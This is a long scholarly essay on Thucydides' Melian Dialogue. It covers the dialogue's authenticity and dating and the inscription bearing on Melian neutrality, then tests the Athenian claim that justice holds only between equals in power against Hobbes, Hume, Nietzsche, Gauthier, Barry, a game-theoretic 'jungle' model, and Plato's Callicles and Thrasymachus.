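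Dionysius of Halicarnassus complains mainly that the words do not suit the speakers. He says they would be fitting for barbarian kings addressing Greeks, but not for Athenians addressing Greeks whom they had freed from the Persians. He also argues that Thucydides, as an exile, was not present and did not hear about the talks from anyone who was. He therefore treats the dialogue as a composition, and he thinks it fails Thucydides' own rule for speeches at 1.22. He suggests that Thucydides was taking revenge on the city that had banished him.

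Dionysius is too confident about both the speakers and the sources. The Athenians killed the men of Melos, so they were capable of speaking harshly to them. Exile did not stop Thucydides from collecting information about the rest of the war, and Dionysius had no independent evidence that it stopped him from learning what was said at Melos.

George Grote, the nineteenth-century English historian of Greece, made a better objection. He argued that conquerors normally justify themselves, with a sham if they have no good reason. The Athenian envoys at Melos refuse to do even this, so Grote concluded that Thucydides had composed the exchange to dramatise the attitude of a confident conqueror. Other Athenian speakers in the *History* do defend the empire, which gives his argument some support. But one of them, Euphemus, tells the Sicilian city of Camarina that he will not make fine phrases about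 Athens having beaten the Persians alone (6.83). His bluntness could reflect how Athenian diplomats really spoke or how Thucydides liked to portray them.

Bosworth answers Grote by pointing to the circumstances of the talks. He accepts Hobbes's view that the generals had no authority to debate whether to take the island, and adds that Athenian assemblies had punished commanders who disappointed them or negotiated on their own. The envoys were also speaking without a public audience, to oligarchs who stood to lose power, so Bosworth thinks only blunt language had any chance of persuading them. His argument makes the tone believable, but it can't establish what the envoys said.

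Other modern scholars attribute more of the dialogue to Thucydides himself. Antony Andrewes, in the standard historical commentary, treated it as the product of Thucydides' own reflections on the morality of power. Colin Macleod compared its methods with those of the sophists, professional teachers of argument. M. Amit thought that the Melians had the upper hand in the debate, which would be surprising if Thucydides were simply repeating a report from the Athenian side.

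The most plausible account lies between these positions. The two sides probably did talk in private and at some length, with the Athenians pressing the danger and the Melians appealing to justice, Sparta and the gods. Thucydides supplied the order, balance and phrasing. Quoting 5.89 as the words of an Athenian official is therefore unsafe, but the passage is good evidence of what a well-informed Athenian thought such an official could say. That is enough for many interpretations. James, for instance, judges the envoys as Thucydides portrays them and makes no claim about the real ones.

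### Was Melos neutral?

An inscription from Sparta complicates Thucydides' statement that Melos was at first neutral. It lists gifts to the Spartan war effort, including twenty minas of silver from the Melians, about 12.5 kilograms. That is roughly a thirtieth of what Athens demanded from Melos in 425/4. The inscription also records a second Melian gift, but the amount is lost.

The list has no date. William Loomis, who republished it with a newly found fragment in 1992, argued for about 427. He reasoned that the Melians could not have given money between 416 and 405, because the men were dead and their children enslaved. The list also mentions a warship, which suggested to him that Sparta was active at sea at the time, and he connected it with a Spartan fleet that sailed to Ionia, on the coast of Asia Minor, in 427. An Oxford database entry, CHANGE's *Contribution of Chian exiles to the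 Spartan war fund*, gives a wider range, about 427 to 412.

Bleckmann prefers a date of about 409. He argues that even fifty survivors could have organised themselves in exile and called themselves "the Melians". The people of Aegina, who are also on the list, did much the same after Athens expelled them. Twenty minas is a small sum for a prosperous island but reasonable for refugees, who could have borrowed it or drawn on deposits at Delphi.

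Bleckmann also cites the other donors. Ephesus gave 1,000 darics (Persian gold coins), worth more than four and a half talents in total, yet it stayed in the Athenian alliance until 413 or 412. Pro-Spartan exiles from Chios also gave money. Such a group certainly existed shortly before 409, but historians have to assume one for 427. Bleckmann admits he cannot prove his date, but it requires fewer assumptions about the other donors than 427 does.

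| Date of the gift | Consequence for Melian neutrality | Consequence for the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raid of 426 | Melos was helping Sparta while supposedly neutral, and the raid may have been a response | The envoys pass over a real grievance |
| Between the raid and 416 | The gift fits Thucydides' statement that the Melians went to war after the raid | The envoys pass over a grievance that Athens had provoked |
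| About 409 | The gift has no bearing on what Melos did before 416 | Some Melians survived and could have described the talks |

Even the earliest date would give Athens only a weak case in 416, because the gift would have been more than ten years old and Athens had since made peace with Sparta. The encyclopaedia article *Athens and Melos* argues that Melian sympathy for Sparta was no threat during that peace and that Athens attacked to expand its empire. The historian Michael Seaman, whose 1997 study is cited in the encyclopaedia article *Siege of Melos*, found no solid evidence of any special charge against the island.

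People who call Melos neutral in 416 also go further than Thucydides does. His Melians ask at 5.94 to be friends "instead of enemies", which implies that they were enemies when they spoke. They were asking for neutrality, which they may or may not have practised before 426.

### When did Thucydides write it?

At 5.26 Thucydides mentions the end of the Athenian empire and the capture of the city's walls, so he was still working on book 5 after Athens lost the war in 404. Some scholars think he wrote or revised the dialogue then too. Their best evidence is at 5.90 and 5.91, where the Melians warn of terrible vengeance if Athens falls and the envoys reply that a power like Sparta is not cruel to those it defeats. The exchange looks like hindsight because Sparta did spare Athens in 404, although some of its allies wanted to destroy the city.

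Andrewes thought that Thucydides could have written the dialogue during the war, and Bosworth agrees. The Athenian envoys treat defeat by Sparta and defeat by rebellious subjects as separate dangers, but the two came together when many of Athens' subjects revolted and joined the Spartan side. Bosworth suggests that the envoys are imagining a defeat on land that leaves the empire intact, which is what the Peloponnesians had hoped for in the first years of the war. This is a good but not conclusive argument that Thucydides wrote without hindsight, since a careful writer could have kept his speakers of 416 ignorant of what was coming.

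The realist reading hardly depends on the date, because whether Thucydides wrote in 415 or 403 doesn't affect the truth of a claim about how strong states behave. Readings that connect Melos with the disaster in Sicily require him to have written or revised the passage after 413, though not necessarily after 404. The date matters most to readers who take the Melians' warning to refer to the fall of Athens. If Thucydides wrote it before 404, the warning was a guess that turned out to be partly right. Writing after 404 would also have given him better access to witnesses, because his exile was over and he could have questioned Athenians who had been on Melos.

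## Can justice hold only between equals in power?

Whether the Athenian thesis is true depends on what it means, not on who first stated it. Readers have interpreted 5.89 in at least three ways.

| Thesis | Claim | Consequence for Melos |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | People settle disputes by asking who is in the right only where each side can constrain the other | Appeals to justice will get the Melians nowhere |
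| No obligation | Without that balance of power, neither side owes the other justice | Athens does the Melians no injustice by attacking, and they do Athens none by resisting |
| Entitlement | The stronger side has a right to take what it wants | The Melians do wrong if they resist |

### What the Greek supports

The Greek does not support the entitlement thesis, because it describes what the strong do as possible, not as just. The envoys have also just declined to argue that Athens rules by right. If they had thought that strength itself confers a right to rule, they could have said so and claimed justice for their own side, as Callicles does in Plato's *Gorgias*. Simon Hornblower sums up the Athenian position as might excluding right, which differs from the claim that might is right.

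Choosing between the other two is harder. The Greek wording is descriptive, with no word for "ought" or "obligation", but it also has no word for "only". Crawley and Smith both add "only" in their translations, which is a fair inference from the contrast with the strong and the weak.

Some translators go further, turning a remark about when people judge by right into one about when right exists. In Bernhard Zimmermann's German version, on a sheet headed Thukydides, *Hist. 5,89*, right *gilt* ("is valid") only where forces are equal. Warner, in Thucydides' *Melian Dialogue*, makes "the standard of justice" itself depend on equal power to compel.

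The envoys' choice of noun also favours the descriptive reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Theories of Justice* explains that Greek formed an abstract word for the virtue of justice, *dikaiosune*, from the older *dikaion*, "just". The envoys use the older word in the plural, so they are talking about claims of justice and when such claims are heard. Andrewes read the dialogue similarly. According to Bosworth, he thought it illustrated the truth that great powers in fact pursue their own interests. The envoys may well have believed the no-obligation thesis too, but they do not state it.

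The descriptive thesis could be true even if the other two are false. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have little chance of getting a dispute with the landlord settled on its merits, but it doesn't follow that the landlord owes the tenant nothing. People who point out this kind of disadvantage are usually objecting to it.

The entitlement thesis also conflicts with the no-obligation thesis, so it cannot follow from it. If justice has no place between Athens and Melos, it binds neither of them, and the Melians wrong nobody by staying behind their walls or killing the besiegers' guards at night. But if Athens had a right to take the city, the Melians would have a duty to hand it over. Legal theorists make the same distinction between a liberty, which is only the absence of a duty, and a claim, which imposes a duty on somebody else.

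Even as a description, the thesis that justice holds only between equals in power has exceptions, some of them in Thucydides. In the speech at Sparta in 432 BC, the Athenians complain that they are called litigious because they let courts settle contract disputes with their allies under impartial laws. They say nobody reproaches harsher empires in this way because, in Crawley's translation, "where force can be used, law is not needed" (1.77). The remark fits the thesis, but the speakers present Athens as a partial exception.

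Just before this, in Smith's translation of Thucydides, they say that rulers deserve praise if they have been "more observant of justice than they might have been", given their power (1.76). People can deserve praise for giving more than they owe, so this does not flatly contradict the no-obligation thesis. But the speakers call the conduct justice rather than kindness, so they seem to have thought that a ruler could treat a subject justly or unjustly.

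### Hobbes and Hume

The no-obligation thesis has had more careful defenders than the envoys, including Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, twenty-two years after his translation of Thucydides. In chapter 13 he argues that people are roughly equal in the respect that matters most, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else and to accept a common power that will keep the peace. For Hobbes, justice means keeping agreements, and it begins once a common power makes it safe to rely on them.

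Hobbes's account differs somewhat from the thesis of 5.89. On his account, two equally strong cities with nobody above them would still have no justice between them. Their equality would only give them a motive to set up a power that could enforce justice.

In chapter 31, Hobbes also derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, and says that a man with such power could have ruled everyone else at his own discretion. This is very close to the entitlement thesis, but no human being meets the condition, since even the strongest man is vulnerable when he sleeps. An Athenian could answer that cities don't have this weakness, and that they differ in strength far more than people do. The assumption of rough equality, though reasonable for individuals, fits Athens and Melos poorly.

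Hobbes says in chapter 20 that a defeated enemy who asks for quarter gains only a delay while the victor decides whether to let him live. By this standard, Athens broke no agreement with the Melians, who had surrendered unconditionally. But Hobbes also holds that hurting people with no future good in view is cruel and against the law of nature (chapter 15). If the killings served no purpose, he could condemn them as cruel without calling them unjust.

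David Hume comes nearer to the Athenian envoys' position in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and supports this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. If everything were abundant, or if people cared as much for others as for themselves, nobody would have thought of property. In a shipwreck or a famine, people may take what they need to survive.

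He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", he says, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted. We would have no society with them, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

Hume's argument supports Athens less than it might seem to. By justice he mainly means the rules of property and promising, so he denies his imagined creatures less than the word suggests. He keeps the duty of humanity, which would forbid killing the men of a city that had surrendered. His argument also covers only creatures incapable of *any* resistance, not every weaker party, and the Melians raided the siege wall twice.

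Hume thinks the strong tend to misjudge how far they stand above others. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that we stood above them as we stand above animals, and to abandon humanity as well as justice. He adds that women in many nations live in something like slavery, although they are commonly able to "break the confederacy" of the men and share their rights.

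Hume's argument also more or less assumes what an opponent would want him to prove, that the powerless don't count when people work out what justice is good for. He says that justice towards the weak creatures would be "totally useless", but it would be extremely useful to the creatures. He had earlier traced the rules of justice to their usefulness *to the public*, so the restraints are useless only if the public does not include the creatures. Hume leaves them out because they are too weak to belong to society.

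### Nietzsche and Gauthier

Friedrich Nietzsche was the first of these writers to credit the idea to Thucydides. In section 92 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he says that justice originated between parties of roughly equal power, as Thucydides rightly grasped in the "terrible" conversation between the Athenian and Melian envoys. Where neither side is clearly superior, a fight would hurt both and settle nothing, so they come to terms. Justice thus begins as a kind of exchange, in which each side gets what it values more than what it gives up. Over time people forget this purpose and, after centuries of teaching children to admire just actions, come to think such actions are unselfish.

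Nietzsche still referred readers to the passage nine years later, in the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality*, where he calls equilibrium the presupposition of all contracts and therefore of all law. But he is explaining where justice came from, which does not settle how far it now extends. Chemistry grew out of alchemy but did not keep its aim of making gold. If people have come to value justice for its own sake, they may apply it to those who could never have bargained for it.

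The next section of *Human, All Too Human* is less famous and fits Melos better. Nietzsche writes that a besieged town that submits to a greater power on terms has something to bargain with, because its people could burn the town and kill themselves, depriving the conqueror of the prize. This gives the weaker side rights, though lesser ones. He says slaves likewise have rights to the extent that they are useful to their masters. He then quotes a Latin maxim that each person has as much right as he has power, and corrects it to as much right as others *believe* he has power.

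At 5.89, justice requires both sides to be under equal compulsion. Nietzsche in effect changes this condition, so that a side able to exert a little compulsion has a little right. On this view, the Melians had some standing while Athens still wanted to take the city intact and avoid a siege, but almost none after they surrendered unconditionally.

The fullest modern version is by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to derive morality from a bargain among people who each want to do as well as possible for themselves. They accept limits on what they may do because everyone gains if everyone keeps to them, and because each person benefits from being someone others can trust to do so. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality, because they have too little to offer in exchange.

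Melos had something to offer, since Athens wanted tribute and would have preferred not to fight for it. For Gauthier the question is where the bargaining starts. The disagreement point is what each side is left with if there is no deal, and at 5.93 the envoys put it at the destruction of Melos. Gauthier rejects this because he requires a starting point from which nobody has improved their own position by worsening someone else's, so the harm Athens threatens cannot count as something it contributes to the bargain. His starting point is therefore the same as the Melians', the independence they had before the fleet came.

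To explain why a much stronger party should accept that starting point, Gauthier tells a story about masters who offer to free their slaves in return for the same services, given willingly. Both sides gain, since the masters save the expense of whips and chains. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves see no reason to go on serving on terms that only coercion had made attractive, so a bargain made under threat lasts only as long as the threat. The argument is good where coercion is expensive to maintain, but Athens had a fleet in the Aegean anyway. Where threats take little extra effort, the stronger party has little reason to give them up, and Gauthier's theory comes close to the no-obligation thesis.

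### The Melian reply and a modern objection

The Melians make an early argument of the same kind at 5.90, in Smith's version of Thucydides, when they appeal to "the principle of the common good" on the ground that Athens itself may one day need its protection.

The argument works like insurance. Suppose that Athens loses *c* now by sparing the weak, and that it will itself fall with probability *p*. Let *L* be the extra harm it would suffer from a merciless victor, and *q* the amount by which its own restraint lowers the chance of meeting one. Restraint is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. *L* is enormous for a city, and no Greek power could safely assume that *p* was zero. The doubtful term is *q*, because a single act may do little to preserve a custom of mercy.

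The Melians thus argue from the premise that justice needs a balance of power, and point out that the balance may shift. The envoys consider only the summer of 416, when Athens can compel Melos without being compelled in return. Over a few decades, Athens might face compulsion too. But the argument does not help Hume's creatures, who will never be strong enough to compel humans in return.

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, rejected the whole approach in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He observed that we normally think justice matters most when power is extremely unequal, because people who can't defend their own interests need to appeal to what is right. Barry called the tradition of Hobbes and Gauthier "justice as mutual advantage" and contrasted it with "justice as impartiality", under which terms are just if nobody could reasonably reject them, however weak their position. The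 strong then have a motive to comply if they want to be able to justify their conduct to others on such terms, and he thought many people do want this.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), traces the problem to a confusion between who makes a society's rules and whom the rules are for. In contract theories, the parties who make the bargain are also the ones it protects. But someone who cannot bargain or threaten anyone can still have a life that goes well or badly. Nussbaum's main cases are people with disabilities, people in poor countries and other animals. She argues that each is owed a minimum, set by what a decent life for that kind of creature involves.

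A defender of the envoys could reply that Barry's intuition comes from life under a government. A worker can take a large employer to court because the state is stronger than both of them, so both are still under compulsion. The Melians had no court to go to, which explains why their appeal to justice failed. It does not show that the appeal was mistaken, unless having an obligation only means being likely to suffer for ignoring it.

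If that is what the thesis means, it has strange consequences. Killing the Melian men would have been unjust if a Spartan fleet had been in the harbour but not otherwise, although the Athenians would have done the same thing to the same people. A conqueror could also cancel his obligations by disarming the people he owed them to. The Melians could hurt Athens somewhat during the siege but not after it, so Athens would have owed them least once it had them entirely in its power. Someone can accept all this, and perhaps Hobbes would have. But that is a lot to accept for a thesis that its supporters have mostly assumed, and it makes the Melians' case look much stronger than the envoys allowed.

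### A model of the jungle

Economists have modeled a world in which the strong take what they can. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) replace ownership and trade with a publicly known ranking of agents by strength. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, restate the model with one house per agent. An assignment of houses is a *jungle equilibrium* if no agent prefers a weaker agent's house to their own.

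Take three agents and three pieces of land, and let Agent 1 be stronger than Agent 2, who is stronger than Agent 3.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | port | farm | rock |
| 2 | port | farm | rock |
| 3 (weakest) | farm | port | rock |

Letting the agents choose in order of strength gives the equilibrium. Agent 1 takes the port, Agent 2 takes the farm, and Agent 3 gets the rock. Agent 2 would rather have the port but cannot take it from Agent 1, and Agent 3 cannot take anything from anyone. Who was there first makes no difference. If Agent 3 had cleared and planted the farm himself, Agent 2 would still evict him.

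The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other assignment would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If there were such an assignment, the strongest agent whose house it changed would have to prefer his new house. But a weaker agent held that house in the equilibrium, so the stronger agent would already have taken it.

Efficiency is a weak test, so passing it is not much of a point in favour of the strong. Four of the six possible assignments in the example pass, and in two of those four the weakest agent has the farm. Richter and Rubinstein prove that with houses *every* efficient assignment is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength, so the theorem can't be used to judge which ranking, or which outcome, is good. In his closing comments to the 2007 paper, Rubinstein calls it a rhetorical exercise. He wanted economics students to notice that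 their textbooks praise markets with theorems that hold equally well in a jungle.

The model also rests on assumptions that did not hold at Melos. One is that the stronger agent loses nothing by seizing what he wants. As Richter and Rubinstein describe it, the stronger agent turns up at the door, and the weaker one recognises his weakness and moves out. The Athenian envoys hoped the Melians would likewise give in without a fight.

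Suppose instead that each agent values his first choice at 10, his second at 6 and the rock at 1, and that an attacker loses 6 by evicting somebody. Now it is stable for Agent 1 to hold the port, Agent 2 the rock and Agent 3 the farm. Agent 2 could still win a fight for the farm, but he would gain 5 and lose 6. Agent 3 keeps his land without being anybody's equal in power, because he can make an attacker lose more in the fight than the attacker would gain by taking the land.

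The model also excludes coalitions. Suppose that Agents 2 and 3, who hold the farm and the rock respectively in the original equilibrium, are together stronger than Agent 1. If they drive Agent 1 out of the port, Agent 2 can take it and Agent 3 can have the farm. Both then have their first choice, so Agent 1 can't offer either of them anything better to change sides. Agent 3 also has a reason to keep helping Agent 2, who would come back for the farm if he lost the port. Individual strength no longer settles who gets what, and Hobbes made a similar point about the weak joining with others. The Melians were relying on a coalition with Sparta, but Sparta did not come to their aid.

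The model also assumes that each agent can use only a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that without this limit the strongest agent would get everything, and Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, applies that case to a powerful AI. In the basic model, strength is the same everywhere, whereas Athens was strongest at sea and Sparta on land. When Richter and Rubinstein let strength depend on which house is in dispute, a stable assignment still exists, but there may be several.

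The model fits the Athenian case worst in assuming that agents care only about their own houses. The envoys wanted Melos largely because of what Athens's subjects would think if it stayed free. Richter and Rubinstein give an example in which agents do care where others live. Three houses stand in a circle, and each of the two stronger agents wants to live immediately clockwise of the other. The weakest agent always has a house wanted by one of them, who forces him to swap, so no arrangement lasts.

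### What "can" has to mean

In the model, "the strong do what they can" is true by assumption. Outside the model, its truth depends on what "can" means. If "can" covers whatever the strong end up doing, nobody could refute the claim, because a city that spared its neighbour would count as having been unable to bring itself to attack. In that sense, the weak also do what they can.

If "can" means physical ability, the claim that the strong do what they can is false, because Athens could have taken more than its envoys asked for in the terms they called moderate.

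A useful meaning has to lie between these. In this sense, the strong can take something if the people affected and any allies cannot inflict enough harm to outweigh its value to the taker. Only harm that other people inflict should count, such as lost ships, revolts and reprisals. If the taker's own scruples counted too, the sentence would become irrefutable again. We also need evidence of what the strong want that is independent of what they take.

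On this reading, the envoys claim that the strong take what they want when nobody can deter them, whether or not it is just. This is sometimes false. In 1807 Britain banned its own slave trade, which had been very profitable, and for decades afterwards it paid for naval patrols against other countries' slave ships, though the captives on board could do almost nothing to Britain. It is hard to explain all of this policy without the campaigners who thought the trade was wrong, although some historians have argued that self-interest explains it.

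The Athenian claim that justice applies only between parties under equal compulsion is a fairly good generalisation about politics if we add "usually" and change "equal compulsion" to "enough compulsion", since the weak can often protect themselves with much less than equal power. Even then, it would not have supported the envoys' case, because it only describes how strong cities usually behave, and the Athenians could still choose how to treat Melos.

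## How does the Athenian position differ from those of Callicles and Thrasymachus?

The Athenian envoys, like Thrasymachus and Callicles in Plato's dialogues, side with the strong against ordinary ideas of justice, but the three positions are quite different. The envoys say that everyone with enough power rules, Thrasymachus says that justice serves whoever is in power, and Callicles says that nature entitles the strong to more. Readers often group them together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus*, people who take Thrasymachus to mean that might makes right frequently connect him with the Athenians at Melos.

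Plato wrote both dialogues after the Peloponnesian War but set them in the lifetime of his teacher Socrates, who argues against both men. Thrasymachus was a real teacher of rhetoric from Chalcedon, on the Bosporus, who was working in Athens by 427 BC. Few of his own words survive. Callicles is known only from Plato's work, and Plato may have invented him, according to Rachel Barney's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

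### What the two characters claim

Thrasymachus tells Socrates that justice is "nothing else than the advantage of the stronger" (338c, in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation of Plato's *Republic*). He uses "the stronger" to mean the government. He argues that democracies and tyrants each make laws to suit themselves, tell their subjects that obedience is just, and punish anyone who disobeys. He later compares rulers to shepherds, who fatten their sheep for the owner's benefit, and calls justice another person's good (343b–c). He says just people do worse in business and pay more tax. He adds that people punish burglars but call a tyrant happy if he robs and enslaves a whole city.

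These claims conflict. If justice is the ruler's advantage, a greedy tyrant acts justly, but if justice is another person's good, he acts unjustly, and Thrasymachus himself calls him completely unjust. Barney takes the claims as slogans about what just behaviour usually leads to, not as definitions. On her reading, Thrasymachus uses "justice" as most Greeks did, to mean obeying the law and not grabbing more than one's share, and he thinks people who practise it let others use them.

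Callicles thinks that the weak make the laws. In W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation of Plato's *Gorgias*, he says that the weak are the majority, and that they frighten the strong by calling it unjust to want more than an equal share (483b–c). He argues that nature shows, among both animals and states, that it is right for the better and abler to have more, and he gives Xerxes' invasion of Greece and Darius' invasion of Scythia as examples. He expects that a man with enough force of character will one day break free of the rules and make himself master, and that natural justice will then be plain to see (484a).

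| | Thrasymachus | Callicles | The Athenians at Melos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim describe or justify? | Describes how governments use justice, and praises injustice on a large scale | Justifies the rule of the strong | Describes what gods and men do, and uses this as an excuse |
| Cities or persons? | Mainly rulers and subjects within a city | Mainly exceptional men, with invading kings as evidence | Cities, under a law that covers everyone |
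| What becomes of "justice"? | It keeps its usual meaning but is for fools | It splits into a false conventional kind and a true natural kind | The envoys set it aside |
| Are the weak to blame? | The just are simpletons | The weak invented equality to hold down the strong | Only for misjudging their chances |

### Justification and excuse

Barney breaks Callicles' argument into steps. We can learn what is naturally just by observing nature, and we observe it best where human conventions don't apply, among animals and between states. There the strong dominate the weak, so it is naturally just that they should. The Athenian envoys agree that the strong dominate the weak, but they never say that we can learn what is just from nature. Without that premise, which is the most doubtful part of Callicles' argument, their claim doesn't establish who is in the right.

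Still, the envoys use their law of nature to answer the Melians' claim to be righteous men facing unjust ones (5.104), and they say that nothing they "demand or do" should deprive them of the gods' favour. The Greek verb translated as "demand", *dikaioumen*, is formed from the word for "just" and can mean to claim as a right, so their speech keeps some idea of justice. But the envoys rely mainly on necessity, and people usually plead necessity to avoid blame, which they can do without claiming to have acted well.

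The Athenians' appeal to necessity fails as an excuse if they could have left Melos alone. Callicles' justification would still hold, because he thinks the strong are right to take more whether or not they have to.

Thrasymachus would have approved of the conquest and also called it unjust. When Socrates asks him about a city that unjustly enslaves others, he says that the best city will do this most, since its injustice is the most complete (351b). His definition of justice as the advantage of the rulers fits Melos less well, because the Melians did not yet live under Athenian rule. His comparison of rulers to shepherds, who look after sheep for profit, fits better. The envoys give roughly the same reason for wanting Melos to survive, saying that Athens will profit from it (5.91–93).

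The envoys also accuse the Spartans of considering "what is expedient just", in Smith's translation of Thucydides. The Greek for "expedient" is the word Thrasymachus uses for "advantage" when he defines justice as the advantage of the stronger. The envoys are criticizing the Spartans, so they apparently think the just and the expedient are different, which is hard to reconcile with Thrasymachus' definition.

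Callicles' position would have suited the Athenian envoys poorly. He despises the many, and Athens was a democracy, so by his standards the city that sent the fleet to Melos was a city of the weak. An Athenian who accepted his example of Xerxes would also have to say that Xerxes was in the right when he invaded Greece and burned Athens. The envoys need only say that Xerxes did what anyone with his power would have done.

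The Athenian envoys also disagree with Callicles about what the weak are like. Callicles says that the many praise justice and self-control because they are too unmanly to satisfy their own desires (492a–b). The envoys think the Melians would behave just as Athens does if they had the power, so they treat weakness as a circumstance rather than a defect of character. They do call the Melians foolish, but for trusting in Sparta and in hope.

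The Syracusan Hermocrates makes a similar remark about human nature at 4.61, while urging the Sicilian cities to unite against Athens. He says that he blames those who are too ready to submit, not those who want to rule, whereas the Athenians blame the Melians for refusing to submit. Hermocrates and the Athenians could both accept the law at 5.105 and still disagree about what a weak city should do.

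### Callicles' law of nature and the Athenian one

Angelini (2025) points out in *Nature, Law, and Religion in Ancient Greek Philosophical Traditions* that the expression "law of nature" does not appear in Greek before Plato. Callicles uses it at 483e. *Nomos*, the Greek for "law", also means custom or convention, and Callicles has just contrasted it with nature, so his phrase sounds like a contradiction. Lamb notes in his translation of Plato that Callicles is boldly stretching the word to mean any general rule.

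The envoys come very close to Callicles' phrase "law of nature". They say that men always rule where they can "by a necessity of their nature", and in the next sentence they call this a *nomos*, or law. Both passages also use forms of *tithemi*, the ordinary verb for laying down a law, to deny that human lawmakers are responsible. Callicles says that his law is not the one "we" lay down, and the envoys say that they did not lay down theirs.

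But Callicles presents his law as the nature *of right*, while the Athenian law doesn't mention right. His law can also be broken, and he thinks cities break it all the time by catching their best men young, like lion cubs, and taming them with talk of equality. The Athenian law is supposed to hold always. If a strong city left a weak neighbour alone, it would violate Callicles' law but show that the Athenian law is false.

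The two laws also rest on different evidence. Around 700 BC the poet Hesiod wrote that Zeus lets fish, beasts and birds eat each other but has given justice to human beings. Callicles takes the animals as his guide, while the envoys appeal to the gods, who they say behave just as men do. The historical Thrasymachus seems to have had a third view. In a surviving fragment, he says that the gods take no notice of human affairs, or they would not have overlooked justice, the greatest of goods. This is hard to reconcile with what Plato's Thrasymachus says.

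### Would Socrates' replies work against the Athenians?

Socrates gets Thrasymachus to admit that rulers sometimes give orders that are bad for themselves (339c–e). Thrasymachus also thinks it just to obey rulers, so on his account it is sometimes just to do what harms the stronger. Cleitophon suggests that by "the advantage of the stronger" Thrasymachus meant whatever the stronger believe to be their advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this reading and says that a ruler in the strict sense never makes mistakes.

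Socrates' point that rulers can mistake their own interest creates a contradiction in Thrasymachus' definition of justice, but the Athenian envoys offer no such definition. They state a law that the strong rule where they can (5.105), which could be true even if ruling did the strong no good. Socrates' point does apply to their argument that taking Melos will make the empire safer (5.97), because rulers can be wrong about that. The envoys can't reply, as Thrasymachus does, that a ruler in the strict sense never errs, because they speak for an actual city that could misjudge its interest like any other.

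Socrates next argues that a city, an army or a band of robbers could achieve nothing if its members wronged one another (351c–352c). Completely unjust people could not cooperate even in a crime, so a successful gang must have some justice in it. This is a difficulty for Thrasymachus, who says that injustice is stronger than justice. It does not count against the Athenian thesis, which would lead us to expect justice among robbers, since each of them can hurt the others. The envoys similarly describe the Spartans as behaving well among themselves.

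Socrates' argument about the robbers is a bigger problem for Athens if its allies count as members of the band. Athens relied on their soldiers, even at Melos, although by its own thesis it had little reason to treat them justly. The envoys could answer that fear also holds a group together, a possibility Socrates does not consider. But fear lasts only as long as Athens looks strong, so it would fail after a serious defeat, when Athens would need its allies most.

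Socrates answers Callicles by appealing to the strength of numbers (488b–489b). Callicles has agreed that the stronger and the better are the same. The many together are stronger than one man, so their rules are the rules of the better and must be right by nature. The many believe in equal shares and think doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, so nature and convention agree. Callicles protests that he never meant a crowd of slaves with strong bodies, and redefines the better as the wise and brave.

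This argument doesn't work against the envoys, because they don't think that the stronger are better or have the right beliefs, and so they see the many as just another power. If Athens' subjects combined and overthrew it, as the envoys fear they might, that would be another case of the law at 5.105.

Only one of Socrates' replies contradicts the Athenian law directly. He tells Callicles that friendship, order and justice hold together heaven and earth, gods and men, and that Callicles has missed this because he neglects geometry (507e–508a). If this is true, the envoys are wrong about both gods and men. But Socrates' evidence is the order of the universe, and the envoys would probably have questioned its relevance to Spartan naval power.

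### The debate about nature and convention

In the second half of the fifth century, Greek writers began to contrast *nomos* with *physis*, nature. Richard Bett traces the change in "Nature and Norms", in *The Cambridge Companion to the Sophists*, edited by Billings and Moore (2023). For Hesiod, *nomos* came from Zeus. It could conflict with nature only once people thought of it as a human creation. Archelaus, reportedly a teacher of Socrates, is the first thinker to whom ancient sources attribute the contrast. He held around 450 BC that things are just or shameful by *nomos* and not by nature. Thinkers could accept the contrast without accepting Callicles' conclusions. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras argues that people have to learn justice and that no community survives without it.

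Papyrus fragments of *On Truth*, by the sophist Antiphon, are closer to the Athenian position. Antiphon defines justice as keeping the rules of one's own city, and says that people benefit most from obeying those rules in front of witnesses and following nature when alone. He argues that because laws rest on agreement, breaking them harms only those who are caught, while going against nature harms a person whether or not anyone sees. Ostwald (1990), in *Nomos and Phusis in Antiphon's Peri Alêtheias*, compares this inescapable nature with the necessity at 5.105.

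The resemblance is limited. Antiphon's account of nature is mostly about breathing, seeing, pleasure, pain, life and death, and he argues that everyone is equally fitted by nature to be a Greek or a barbarian. The surviving text mentions no natural drive to rule others. It does list people who fight only in self-defence among those who often act against nature, because they suffer more than they need to. An Athenian could have used this to defend attacking first, though Antiphon seems to have private life in mind. He also advises breaking rules in secret, whereas Athens wanted its subjects to see what happened to Melos.

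The nearest parallel to 5.89 is a speech by Plato's brother Glaucon in book 2 of the *Republic*. Glaucon restates Thrasymachus' case in the hope that Socrates will refute it properly. He says that everyone naturally wants more than their share, but most people lose more by suffering injustice than they gain by doing it. They therefore agree neither to do injustice nor to suffer it, and this agreement is the origin of justice. He adds that anyone with a ring that made him invisible would ignore the agreement, and that a man who could always do wrong and get away with it would be mad to make it (359b).

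Glaucon, like the envoys, makes justice depend on people's inability to wrong each other safely. He also assumes, as they do, that people want much the same things, and Barney notes that he does without Callicles' division of people into the strong and the weak. But Glaucon is talking about citizens who all gain from an agreement, and he has to imagine a magic ring to give one of them the impunity that Athens already had at Melos.

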